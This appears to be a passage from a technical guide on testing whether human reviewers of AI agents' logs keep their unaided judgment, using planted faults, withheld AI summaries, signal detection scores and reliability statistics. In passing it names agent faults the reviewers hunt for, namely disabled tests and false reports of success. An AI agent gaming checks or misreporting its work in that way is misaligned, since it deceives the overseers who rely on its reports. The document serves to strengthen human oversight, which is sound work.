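The company has its logs and dates, but it still has to decide how much to tell its reviewers about the test. It can announce an examination, plant known faults among the logs that reviewers judge every day, or hide the summary and risk score on a random share of those logs.

| | Announced examination | Planted errors | Withheld assistance |
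|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | A prepared set | Prepared faulty logs among real ones | Real logs |
| Summary and score | Off | On, unless the company switches them off | Off |
| What reviewers know | This is a test | Some logs are planted, but not which | The help is missing, but the log may be sound or faulty |
| Right answers | Known in advance | Known in advance for the planted logs | Unknown until someone adjudicates |

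### The announced examination

For an examination, the company sets aside working time, switches off the summary and score, and gives each reviewer the prepared logs in random order. Reviewers record a verdict on each log and, if they flag it, the action they object to. Everyone works under the same conditions, and no real software depends on the verdicts. Because the logs have settled answers, the company can calculate both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

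However, people who know they are taking a test probably read more carefully than they would with 15 more logs waiting. An examination shows what reviewers can do, which may be better than what they usually do. A surprise within the session reduces this problem a little. Casner's pilots, for example, knew they were in a simulator but didn't know that the researchers had disabled the fault warnings.

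Examinations also tend to contain far more faults than ordinary work. At the 1% fault rate found in ordinary work at some companies, a test with 40 faulty logs would need 4,000 logs. Making half the logs faulty reduces the total to 80, but it changes how people judge.

### Why people miss rare faults

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search artificial images of baggage. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this result the low-prevalence effect, where *prevalence* is the share of cases that are faulty.

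Wolfe later helped test it in a hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a single session and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. They also flagged more of the healthy mammograms (27% against 20%), although that difference could be due to chance.

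The session also differed from the clinic in that the radiologists knew it was a study and no patient's treatment depended on it. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less motivated, so it is unlikely to explain the better result.

The low-prevalence effect seems to come mostly from people becoming less willing to report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. The shift was also larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right, which is another reason to withhold the answers until the end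 of a test.

Suppose the 20 reviewers flag 50% of faulty logs and 5% of sound ones when 1% of logs are faulty. In an examination where half the logs are faulty, they might flag 70% of the faulty logs and 13% of the sound ones. In the standard statistical model of such decisions, these rates mean that the reviewers are equally able to tell faulty logs from sound ones in both settings but are more willing to flag logs in the examination.

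| | Examination (100 faulty, 100 sound) | Ordinary work (10 faulty, 990 sound) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty logs flagged | 70 (70%) | 5 (50%) |
| Sound logs flagged | 13 (13%) | about 50 (5%) |
| Share of flags that were right | 84% | 9% |

The company would expect its reviewers to catch seven of the ten faults in ordinary work, but they would catch five because they would flag logs more cautiously than in the examination. Their caution is understandable, since flagging as freely as in the examination would mean investigating about 136 flags to find seven faults.

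Telling reviewers that faults are rare in real work may not solve the problem. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) gave 71 professional airport screeners an hour-long test twice, once with threats in one image out of eight and once with threats in half. The screeners knew the share each time. Their hit and false-alarm rates were both higher when half the images contained threats, but the effect took time to develop fully, so the screeners had to experience the rate, not just hear about it.

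The rarity of each type of fault also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An examination with equal numbers of common and very rare faults could therefore greatly overstate how well reviewers catch the rare ones in their usual work.

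In these experiments, people looked for objects in images, often for only a few seconds each. Someone who spends an hour reading a log may behave differently, and part of the effect in simple searches may come from a habit of pressing the "nothing there" button too quickly. Still, the company should keep the share of faulty logs the same in every round. If the share dropped from 50% in March to 20% in September, reviewers might flag fewer faults without having lost any ability. A share of 20% throughout is a reasonable compromise because it gives 40 faults in 200 logs and is closer to ordinary work than an even split.

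"Ordinary work" also needs a definition. Reviewers who see only the logs that an AI monitor has selected may find faults in a large share of them. If the monitor fails, they have to find rare faults in an unfiltered queue.

### How airports plant fictional weapons

Real bombs and guns rarely turn up in passengers' bags, so airports can't judge screeners by how many they find. Many airports instead use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real bag:

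1. The system selects a small share of bags and adds a threat to each image at a random position.
2. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button.
3. The system immediately reveals whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the image again without it. If not, staff search the bag.
4. The system records a hit or a miss, and the airport calculates each screener's hit rate.

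In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1,199,838 of these events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added threats to 2.9% of bags. Since it chose the threats and positions at random, some screeners could have scored well just by getting easier images.

The researchers therefore measured *reliability*, or how closely a person's score would repeat on an equivalent test. They randomly divided each screener's events into two halves, calculated a hit rate for each half, and checked whether the screeners who did well on one half also did well on the other. They repeated this 10,000 times with different divisions.

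In the periods when the average hit rate was below 90%, about 100 events per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that about 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was measurement error. Buser and colleagues cite guidelines that accept 0.7 for comparing groups. For decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, the guidelines recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

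### How many events a reliable score needs

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The formula follows from dividing the variance of scores on the original test into a share *r* from real differences between people and a share 1 − *r* from error. If everyone takes *k* equivalent tests and their scores are added up, the real differences become *k* times as large. Variance is based on squared differences, so this part of it is multiplied by *k*². The errors are independent and partly cancel out, so their variance is multiplied only by *k*. Real differences then make up *k*²*r* / (*k*²*r* + *k*(1 − *r*)) of the total variance, and dividing the top and bottom by *k* gives the formula.

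To go from 0.7 to 0.9, set *r* to 0.7 and *R* to 0.9:

0.9 = 0.7*k* / (0.3 + 0.7*k*)

0.27 + 0.63*k* = 0.7*k*

*k* = 0.27 / 0.07 ≈ 3.86

If 100 events give a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.9 takes about 386. The average screener had only 345 in half a year. Buser and colleagues checked the formula against their data for up to 100 events, and it fitted well.

The number of events actually required grew over the four years, from 357 in the first half-year to 728 in the last, and averaged 481. As the average hit rate rose, more screeners scored close to the maximum and became harder to tell apart. They may have become better at finding threats or learned to recognize the images, many of which stayed in use for years. A company that plants faults should likewise replace those that nearly everyone finds.

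Collecting events for longer is not always a solution, because a score based on two years of planted faults could be very reliable and still hide a decline that began three months ago.

### Whether the planted threats resembled real ones

Buser and colleagues compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. The screeners caught 79% of these items. Screeners whose hit rate on the projected images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of catching a real item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. An earlier study by other researchers found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

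The screeners also did better on the projected threats than on the real ones. Someone who finds 90% of projected threats may therefore find fewer than 90% of real weapons, but the scores still help to distinguish stronger screeners from weaker ones.

For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images to which the system had added a threat. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic in some way, for example because a weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay where no terrorist would hide it. They found 65% of the images unrealistic when the threat was added to loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was added to a bag. Careful editing of seeded logs should reduce the same problem in log review.

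The system at Buser's airport also could not measure false alarms. Screeners rejected many bags for reasons such as oversized liquids, and the records did not separate these from bags wrongly suspected of containing a weapon. A form for log reviewers can avoid this problem by asking what type of fault they found and in which action.

### What a planted error measures

The X-ray machines at that airport had no automatic explosive detection, so the planted threats tested the screeners' unaided ability. The planted cancers in Evans's study tested the radiologists together with the software, because computer-aided detection had marked the mammograms.

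Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, in the output of AI agents. If a reviewer misses one, the organization could respond with a break, a change of task or retraining. The meaning of a miss depends on what else the reviewer could see, though Mitchell and colleagues regard it as direct evidence of degraded judgment.

Suppose the company plants a log with a disabled test and leaves the AI summary on. A reviewer may catch the fault only because the summary mentions it, or miss it because the summary describes a routine repair. Both results are worth knowing, since reviewers normally work with the summary, but they measure aided performance. **A planted error measures unaided judgment only when the assistance is also absent.**

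Planted errors can also change the ability they are supposed to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for rare letters among similar ones. Extra trials that always contained a target, followed by feedback, made them better at finding targets in the ordinary trials without increasing false alarms. But when students looked for two letters and the extra trials contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other.

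The company should therefore vary the faults it plants and score each type separately. The benefit of planting faults is also uncertain outside simple searches. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each mammogram. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods of helping people find rare targets, and that only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. This method also increased false alarms.

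### Withholding assistance on real logs

To measure unaided judgment in ordinary work, the company can hide the summary and score on a random share of real logs. The Polish colonoscopy trial did something similar when it switched its AI tool off on randomly chosen dates. None of the studies described here tested the method on people who review AI agents, so the following procedure is a proposal:

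1. Software selects 5% of incoming logs at random. It excludes urgent cases and any in which a delay could cause harm.
2. The first reviewer gets the full log, text search and the other permitted resources, but no summary, score or other AI help. The reviewer records a verdict, which the system locks.
3. The same log goes to a second reviewer with the usual assistance. This reviewer does not see the first verdict or know that the log is part of a test.
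4. The company holds the agent's work until both reviewers have finished. If either flags the log, someone investigates before the work goes any further.
5. Adjudicators later settle the right answer for all the selected logs, or for a random sample that includes logs both reviewers approved.

The second review gives each log at least the check it would normally have had. Something unsafe may still pass if both reviewers miss a fault, but the test adds no new way for this to happen. The second reviewers might take less care if they knew a colleague had already read the log, so these logs should look like any others in the queue.

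The software must choose the logs, because reviewers might pick short or easy ones. The monthly quota of logs that reviewers judge before opening the summary could supply these cases, as long as the software assigns them. Mitchell and colleagues propose two related measures, though mainly to protect judgment: moving people between assisted and unassisted work, and having them record their own view before they see an AI recommendation.

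The main strength of this method is that the logs, deadlines and responsibilities are real. But reviewers can see that the summary is missing, so they may read more carefully than usual. Real faults are also scarce. If the 20 reviewers each judge 20 logs a day for 120 working days, or about half a year, they will judge 48,000 logs, 2,400 of them without help. If 1.8% of those 2,400 contain a severe false report of success, the rate Transluce found in one public collection, there will be about 43 such logs, or roughly two per reviewer.

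The company can get more information by planting errors among the unaided logs. With 240 planted faults, each reviewer would get 12. If 100 events give a reliability of 0.7, the Spearman–Brown formula gives about 0.22 for 12. Logs may be more or less informative than X-ray images, but 12 is probably far too few for a decision about one person. The team's average would be much more useful. Planting 240 faults would also raise the share of unaided logs with faults to about 11%, so reviewers might come to expect faults whenever the summary is missing.

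An announced examination every six months is the best main measurement, because every reviewer judges many logs with known answers. Between examinations, logs reviewed without assistance, some with planted faults, can show whether the team does as well in ordinary work.

### What review time and override rates can reveal

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest looking for signs of declining oversight in the records that reviewers' software already keeps:

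- Review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, or does not increase when the agent's work becomes more complex.
- Reviewers override the agent less often over time or as its work becomes more complex.
- Reviewers stop asking for additional information when the stakes rise.

These signs are easy to collect and can give an early warning of inattention. If a reviewer approves a log of several hundred actions in 40 seconds, they almost certainly did not read it. Inattention may be a major cause of missed faults. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) bases its conclusion on a study of 60 people searching for rare and common targets.

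But none of these signs measures unaided judgment. The reviewer who spent 40 seconds on the log might have easily found the disabled test if they had read it, while another might read the log for an hour and still not recognize the disabled test as a fault. Review time can fall because reviewers become more skilled, and overrides can become rarer because the agent makes fewer mistakes. Even an accurate record of attention would only describe how people work when they have the summary.

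The signs become less useful once people know they are being judged on them. This is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working when it becomes a target. For example, reviewers who must spend at least ten minutes on each log can leave it open while they answer email.

### Consent, surveillance and safe removal

Hidden tests require people to work without knowing which cases are real, so the company should ask for their consent beforehand. All 14 radiologists in Evans's study agreed in writing to take part, and none reported recognizing a planted case in the clinic. The researchers could therefore get consent to the method without revealing which cases were planted. The airport screeners also knew that the system monitored their detection performance.

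Reviewers should know what the company records, who can see it, how long it keeps the data and what happens after a poor result. Mitchell and colleagues warn that behavioral monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers can reuse the data to evaluate performance. At some airports, scores already lead to rewards or penalties, and EU rules require additional training for screeners who score below a threshold. If the company says it will use the results only to plan training, it should give managers team averages and restrict access to individual scores.

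The company also has to stop a planted fault from causing real work or real harm. Evans's team gave the planted mammograms fictitious names and numbers and blocked them from official interpretation. A radiologist learned that a case was planted only on trying to enter a final abnormal report. For agent logs, the company could take the following precautions:

- Plant the fault in a copy of the log and leave the actual software unchanged.
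- Give each copy a hidden identifier and keep a list of all planted logs where reviewers cannot see it.
- Intercept the verdict before it reaches the engineers or any system that acts on approvals.
- Keep planted logs and their verdicts out of incident statistics and AI training data.
- At the end of each day, compare the list with the queue and account for every planted log.

Airports tell screeners immediately that a threat was fictional. A coordinator at the company can instead close the planted case quietly and give reviewers the answers at the end of the round, if they agreed to this in advance. The delay keeps the answers from influencing later verdicts.

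Buser and colleagues point out that feedback can also mislead screeners, who may wrongly conclude that a bag is safe when the system reports no fictional threat. Similarly, a reviewer who flags a real fault and learns that the company did not plant it could wrongly conclude that there is no fault. Every flag on a real log should therefore go to an investigator, whatever the test system reports.

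## Scoring the test and setting the pass mark

After a round of testing, the company has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each of the 20 reviewers. These average 50% and 5%. The company has to decide whether that is good enough and, after the next round, whether the reviewers have become worse. Both decisions require a number that rises when reviewers get better at telling faulty logs from sound ones, but stays the same when they merely flag more or fewer logs of both kinds.

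### Sensitivity

That number is *sensitivity*, or d′ (read "d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives the point, counted in standard deviations from the middle, below which that percentage of the curve lies. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) = 0. Only 5% of it lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the middle, so z(5%) = −1.645. For the 20 reviewers:

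d′ = 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645

The formula comes from signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues also use to describe how people monitor AI. A reviewer finds each log more or less suspicious. Suspicion of sound logs follows a bell curve, and suspicion of faulty logs follows a second curve of the same width, centered higher. The reviewer flags every log whose suspicion level is above some threshold. If reviewers flag 5% of sound logs, their threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the average suspicion for sound logs. If they also flag half the faulty logs, their threshold equals the average suspicion for faulty logs. The centers of the two curves are therefore 1.645 standard deviations apart, and that distance is d′. At a d′ of 0, the curves coincide and the reviewer is guessing.

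When reviewers move their threshold, both rates change but the distance does not. In the table, d′ is about 1.65 in every row.

| Reviewers' threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct if 20% of logs are faulty | Correct if 50% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to flag | 30% | 1.5% | 84.8% | 64.3% |
| As now | 50% | 5% | 86.0% | 72.5% |
| Quick to flag | 70% | 13% | 83.6% | 78.5% |

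If the team went from the middle row to the top one, a manager who looked only at the hit rate would think the reviewers had lost much of their skill, when they had only become more cautious about flagging. The percentage of correct verdicts can also mislead, because the effect of caution depends on how many logs are faulty. The same change lowers the percentage by 8 points on a test with half the logs faulty, but by about 1 point on a test with 20% faulty.

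*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a large shift of this kind in AI models that check other models' work. Five models judged restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. Each recommendation came with an account of the checks the assistant had supposedly made, and these accounts varied in detail. Overall, the models rejected at least 99% of the faulty recommendations however detailed the account was. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to 96%, a change that the hit rate did not reflect. With hits so close to 100%, d′ is hard to estimate, so the study is better evidence about false alarms than about whether sensitivity stayed constant.

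The same calculation can also show that people have learned something. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a course that showed analysts 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones. Their d′ rose by 0.36. The shift in their threshold was small and not statistically significant, so there was little sign that the uneven mix had just taught them to answer "AI" more often.

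Records of ordinary work rarely allow this calculation. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code in open-source projects over seven months. Over time, the reviewers approved a larger share of the agents' code and wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines, while approving a smaller share of the code written by people. They may have grown careless, but the agents' code may also have improved. The typical submission stayed the same size, but size is a poor guide to quality. Nobody had established which submissions were faulty, so neither a hit rate nor a false-alarm rate can be calculated.

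### When d′ moves with the threshold

d′ stays the same when the threshold changes only if the two bell curves are equally wide. If some faults are obvious and others almost invisible, suspicion varies more among faulty logs than among sound ones, and d′ becomes less reliable.

*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) showed this with airport screeners. For half of the images, the screeners were told to pass a bag only if they recognized every object in it as harmless. Among the 21 screeners who flagged more bags as a result, the hit rate for unfamiliar items rose from 58% to 71%, the false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 25%, and d′ fell from 1.63 to 1.27. These screeners had probably not become worse at the task, since they took longer over each image and looked at the hidden items just as often.

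An alternative measure allows for unequal widths:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here s is the width of the curve for sound cases divided by the width of the curve for faulty ones. If s is 1, d_a equals d′. With s at 0.6, the screeners' d_a was 1.28 before the instruction and 1.19 after it, not a significant difference. In a second experiment, 122 screeners rated their confidence in each verdict, and these ratings gave an estimated s of about 0.5.

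Sterchi and colleagues recommend calculating the score with s at 1 and again with s at 0.5. Suppose the 20 reviewers go from 70% hits and 13% false alarms in March to 50% and 5% in September. With s at 1, their score (d′) stays at about 1.65, but with s at 0.5, their score (d_a) falls from 1.38 to 1.04. The company could not tell whether they had lost skill or only raised their threshold. It should conclude that they have lost skill only if both scores fall. Nobody has measured s for log review, but the company could estimate it by asking reviewers to rate their confidence in each verdict.

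Both formulas also fail when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. Such rates are common in short tests. A reviewer with a true false-alarm rate of 5% has a 36% chance of flagging none of 20 sound logs. A usual correction is to add half a flag to each count and one log to each total, so 40 hits out of 40 become 40.5 out of 41, or 98.8%.

### From a target to a pass mark

Gan and Gan derive the pass mark from two decisions: what share of faults reviewers must detect, and what share of sound cases they may wrongly flag. For 90% detection with 5% false alarms, the required sensitivity is

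d′ = z(90%) − z(5%) ≈ 1.282 + 1.645 ≈ 2.926

Other targets give other marks:

| Faults to detect | d′ needed with 5% false alarms | d′ needed with 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.645 | 0.842 |
| 80% | 2.486 | 1.683 |
| 90% | 2.926 | 2.123 |
| 99% | 3.971 | 3.168 |

The 20 reviewers, at 1.645, are far below the mark for 90%. The company can't use the formula to decide whether 90% is the right target, because that depends on how much damage a missed fault would do and what other protection exists.

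The right-hand column shows how a team could catch more faults during an outage without becoming more skilled. By Gan and Gan's calculation, a team that detects 50% of faults with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect 78.9% if it accepted a 20% false-alarm rate. If 990 of every 1,000 logs are sound, the company would then have to investigate about 200 false alarms instead of 50. This increase in detection requires the two curves to be equally wide. With s at 0.5, as among the airport screeners, detection would rise only to about 66%.

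### Why Gan and Gan square d′

Gan and Gan measure capability in units of d′² because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. Suppose a reviewer reads four independent, equally informative passages of a log. Compared with reading one passage, averaging four impressions halves the random variation, so d′ doubles and d′² quadruples, with each passage adding the same amount to d′².

The 20 reviewers have a d′ of 1.645, so their d′² is 2.71. Gan and Gan, in their example, subtract 0.25 for what people could do without the specific training, which leaves 2.46 for trained skill. The pass mark is a d′ of 2.926, which squares to 8.56, or 8.31 after the same subtraction. By this measure, the team would need about 3.4 times its present trained skill to pass, even though its d′ is already more than half the pass mark.

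The squared scale also helps show how much a tool contributes. In the same example, the team detects 91.1% of faults with an automated checker, again with 5% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 2.993 and a d′² of 8.96. Subtracting the team's unaided 2.71 leaves 6.25 for the checker. The company can compare this figure with the d′² the checker gets alone on the same logs. If that is also 6.25, the reviewers are using the checker fully and adding their own evidence. If the reviewers with the checker score no higher than the checker alone, they may be copying its verdicts or relying on the same clues. A checker that gives only a pass or fail instead of a graded score will also add somewhat less than it could.

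### Holding a reserve

A team that only just meets the requirement when the checker fails may drop below it before help arrives, because new training takes time to work. Gan and Gan illustrate this with a team that loses 10% of its capability each period and whose new training first helps after four periods. The team must cope with the present period and the next three on the skill it already has. If the required capability is 1, a team that starts at 1 falls short at once:

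| | Outage begins | After 1 period | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| Start at 1.372 | 1.372 | 1.235 | 1.111 | 1.000 |

The starting stock is the requirement divided by 0.9 three times, or 1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372 times the requirement. In general, if a share q of capability survives each period and training first helps after L periods, the team must start with 1/q^(L−1) times the requirement.

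For the company's target of 90% detection, the reserve would be 8.31 × 1.372, or 11.40. Adding back the baseline of 0.25 and taking the square root gives a d′ of 3.41. An overseer would therefore have to detect about 96% of faults on the first day to detect 90% three periods later.

The 10% loss is an invented figure. The calculation also assumes that judging logs during the outage does not keep reviewers in practice, though it probably would. The required reserve is smaller if this work does keep them in practice, if trainees are already due to finish, or if the outage ends early. A company that cannot build such a reserve can hold back the agents' work until the checker returns.

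### How far chance moves a score

A reviewer who took an equivalent test the next day would get a somewhat different score. A standard formula by Gourevitch and Galanter gives the approximate variance of d′. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, it is

H(1 − H) / (faulty logs × h_H²) + F(1 − F) / (sound logs × h_F²)

where h_H and h_F are the heights of the bell curve at z(H) and z(F). For 50% and 5%, the heights are 0.399 and 0.103. With 100 faulty and 100 sound logs, the two parts come to 0.016 and 0.045. Their sum is about 0.060, and its square root, the standard error, is about 0.25.

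Most of the uncertainty comes from the sound logs, because five false alarms in 100 could easily have been two or eight. Gan and Gan calculate that using 400 sound logs instead of 100 reduces the standard error to 0.16. The examination suggested earlier, with 40 faulty and 160 sound logs, has a standard error of 0.26, so the lower share of faults reduces precision only slightly, if at all.

In *The sampling distribution of d'*, Miller (1996) compared this formula with exact calculations and found it quite accurate for d′ up to 2.5 with at least 50 to 100 cases of each kind. Short tests also have a bias that depends on their length. Miller simulated experiments in which two groups had identical sensitivity, but one judged 20 cases of each kind and the other 80. The group with the shorter test came out significantly better in 8.8% of the experiments, when chance alone should have produced 2.5%.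 The company should therefore use tests of the same length in every round.

Each sitting's d′ has a standard error of 0.25, so the standard error of the change between two sittings is 0.25 × √2, or about 0.35. By the usual convention, a change is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error. One reviewer's d′ would therefore have to fall by 0.69, from 1.645 to about 0.95. If false alarms stayed at 5%, that reviewer's hit rate would have dropped from 50% to about 25%. Losing a third of their ability to catch faults would not be enough to give the company solid evidence that the reviewer had got worse.

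For the average of 20 reviewers, the standard error shrinks by a factor of √20, to about 0.08. A fall of 0.155 is then enough to count as a decline, which corresponds to a hit rate of about 44%. But if the team's true hit rate had fallen to exactly 44%, the test would miss the fall about half the time because of random error. The company would have an 80% chance of detecting a decline only if the true hit rate fell to about 41%.

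Because of chance, a reviewer whose true sensitivity is exactly at the pass mark of 2.926 will fail half the time. At that level, the standard error with 100 logs of each kind is about 0.27, so a reviewer would need to score almost 3.4 for the company to be 95% confident that they meet the mark. The team's average would need to be only about 3.03 for the same confidence.

### What shared cases do to the error

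The 44% figure depends on the verdicts being independent, but the 20 reviewers judge the same logs. If the September set happens to contain harder faults, all 20 will miss more of them, and adding reviewers will not average this out.

Suppose 75% of reviewers catch each fault in one half of the set, and 25% catch each fault in the other half. Suppose also that 10% of reviewers flag each log in one half of the sound logs, and nobody flags the rest. The average hit rate is still 50% and the average false-alarm rate is still 5%. The company draws 100 logs of each kind at random for March and another 100 of each kind for September. The team's hit rate must now fall to about 40%, rather than 44%, before the change stands out. Even with a thousand reviewers, it would have to fall to about 41%, because the two random draws of logs could still differ in difficulty.

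The rotation described earlier largely solves this, so 44% is about right again. The result then applies only to these logs. To draw conclusions about faults in general, the company needs to test reviewers on many different faults, since they may have forgotten how to spot some kinds and not others.

### Mixed models

A mixed model deals with differences between reviewers and between cases at the same time. It starts from a regression that, as the course notes *Signal Detection Theory* explain, is just signal detection theory written another way. The company would fit all 8,000 verdicts from the two rounds (20 reviewers, 200 logs, two sittings) to one formula:

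P(reviewer i flags log j) = Φ[−k + mT + (d + δT + w_i)X_j + u_i + v_j]

Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a percentage. X_j is 1 if the log is faulty and 0 if it is sound, and T is 0 in March and 1 in September. The other terms have these meanings:

- k is the team's threshold in March, and m is how much readier the team is to flag in September.
- d is the team's sensitivity in March, and δ is its change by September, which is the number the company wants.
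- u_i is how readily reviewer i flags anything, and w_i is how much better or worse than average that reviewer tells faulty logs from sound ones.
- v_j is how suspicious log j looks to everyone.

In the model, a low score is due partly to the reviewer, partly to the log and partly to the passage of time. The model estimates how much reviewers and logs typically vary and accounts for this when calculating the uncertainty in δ.

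Pooling all the verdicts into one hit rate and one false-alarm rate is simpler but can mislead. Rouder and Lu show that analysts who ignore differences between people or items underestimate sensitivity, however much data they collect. Suppose ten reviewers are reluctant to flag, with a hit rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, and ten are quick to flag, with rates of 70% and 13%. Each reviewer has a d′ of about 1.65, but the pooled rates of 50% and 7.25% give a d′ of only 1.46. If the reviewers' thresholds drifted apart between March and September, the pooled score would fall even though nobody had lost any skill.

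Trattner proposes a similar model for fact-checking and warns that the effect may differ between people and between cases. The formula above uses the same δ for everyone, but with several rounds of data, the company could estimate a separate rate of change for each reviewer. Trattner also recommends converting the results back into percentage points, which managers can understand without statistical training.

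### Estimating the rate of loss

The reserve calculation requires q, the share of capability that survives each period. Gan and Gan estimate it from repeated tests with a simple equation:

capability at the next test = q × capability at this test + what practice and training add

Capability is again d′² minus the baseline. If the tests are k periods apart, the earlier capability is multiplied by qᵏ.

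If the reviewers had almost no unaided practice between March and September, the last term is close to zero and the company can divide the September average by the March average. A fall from 50% to 44% detection takes the team's capability from 2.46 to 1.97, so about 80% remains after six months, a loss of roughly 4% a month. Even with rotated sets, the 95% interval for the remaining share is about 63% to 97%, so the monthly loss could be anywhere from 0.5% to 7%.

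Often, some reviewers have practiced between the March and September tests and others have not. The company can then use a regression to predict each reviewer's September score from their March score and their record of practice and training. The coefficient on the March score estimates how much of the reviewers' unaided judgment lasted, and the other coefficients estimate how much each kind of practice or training added.

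Measurement error pushes the coefficient in this regression too close to zero. Reviewers with high March scores were probably somewhat lucky as well as good, and the luck will not repeat in September, while low scorers were probably somewhat unlucky and tend to rise. The March scores therefore predict the September scores less well than true ability would, and the company would think that skill was vanishing faster than it is.

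Measurement error can make the regression greatly underestimate how much capability survives. With 100 faulty and 100 sound logs, the standard error of one reviewer's d′² is about 0.8. If the reviewers' true capabilities vary with a standard deviation of 1, real differences make up 1 / (1 + 0.8²), or 61%, of the variance in scores. If 80% of capability actually survives, the regression estimate will be about 49%.

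Gan and Gan remove the bias by splitting the cases into two halves and scoring each half separately. Leaving practice aside, the corrected estimate is

covariance of half A with the September score / covariance of half A with half B

A covariance measures how far two scores rise and fall together across reviewers. Luck on half A is unrelated to luck on half B or in September, so on average it adds nothing to either covariance, and only real differences between reviewers remain. In the example, the covariances would be 0.8 and 1, which gives the correct 80%.

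The corrected estimate is unbiased but still noisy. With 20 reviewers and one pair of tests, its standard error would be about 40 percentage points, so an estimate of 80% would be almost useless. The company would do better to start with the ratio of averages and switch to the regression once it has several rounds of tests or can combine its data with other teams'.

### Lost skill and the gap between aided and unaided scores

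Trattner separates two comparisons that are easily confused. A manager who sees reviewers catch 80% of faults with the AI summary and 50% without it may confuse the two and conclude that the summary has reduced the reviewers' skill by 30 percentage points.

The *Epistemic Transfer Effect* is the difference in later accuracy on new cases, without the AI, between people who practiced in different ways. The *Tool-Removal Cost* is the difference between accuracy with the tool and without it, measured at one point soon after practice. Despite its name, it measures how much the tool helps at that point and doesn't measure what people could do before they had it.

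Trattner gives an invented example in which people practice with AI, practice without it, or do no extra practice, and later all judge new claims unaided.

| Practice | Later unaided accuracy | Epistemic Transfer Effect of AI practice, compared with this group |
|---|---|---|
| With AI | 70% | |
| Without AI | 70% | 0 points |
| No additional practice | 60% | +10 points |

The Tool-Removal Cost in this example is 20 points. People do much better while they have the AI, but those who practiced with it end up as capable as those who practiced without it, and more capable than those who did not practice. Trattner calls this "verification on loan" relative to practice without AI, because the extra 20 points disappear when the tool is removed.

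For the same reason, a growing gap does not prove that reviewers are losing skill, and a steady gap does not prove that they are keeping it:

| Hit rate, with false alarms at 5% | March | September, after an upgrade to the summary | September, after a loss of skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the summary | 80% | 91% | 70% |
| Without it | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Gap | 30 points | 41 points | 30 points |

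The gap grows in the second column because the tool got better. In the third, it stays at 30 points even though the reviewers got worse. The company therefore has to compare the unaided scores over time.

The order of the tests can also distort the gap. Trattner reports a study in which 552 adults practiced checking health claims in one of three ways, two of which involved AI. Afterwards, people in the AI groups judged four new claims with the AI and then four without it. Accuracy was 19 points lower without the AI in one group and 28 points lower in the other. Because the unaided claims always came last, tiredness or practice may have affected the scores. A company measuring the gap should randomize which logs each reviewer judges with the summary and in what order.

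The company would need to measure the Epistemic Transfer Effect to learn whether the summary weakens judgment. Measuring it requires a randomly chosen group of reviewers who work without the summary for months, and a baseline test to distinguish lost skill from slower learning.

### When no decline appears

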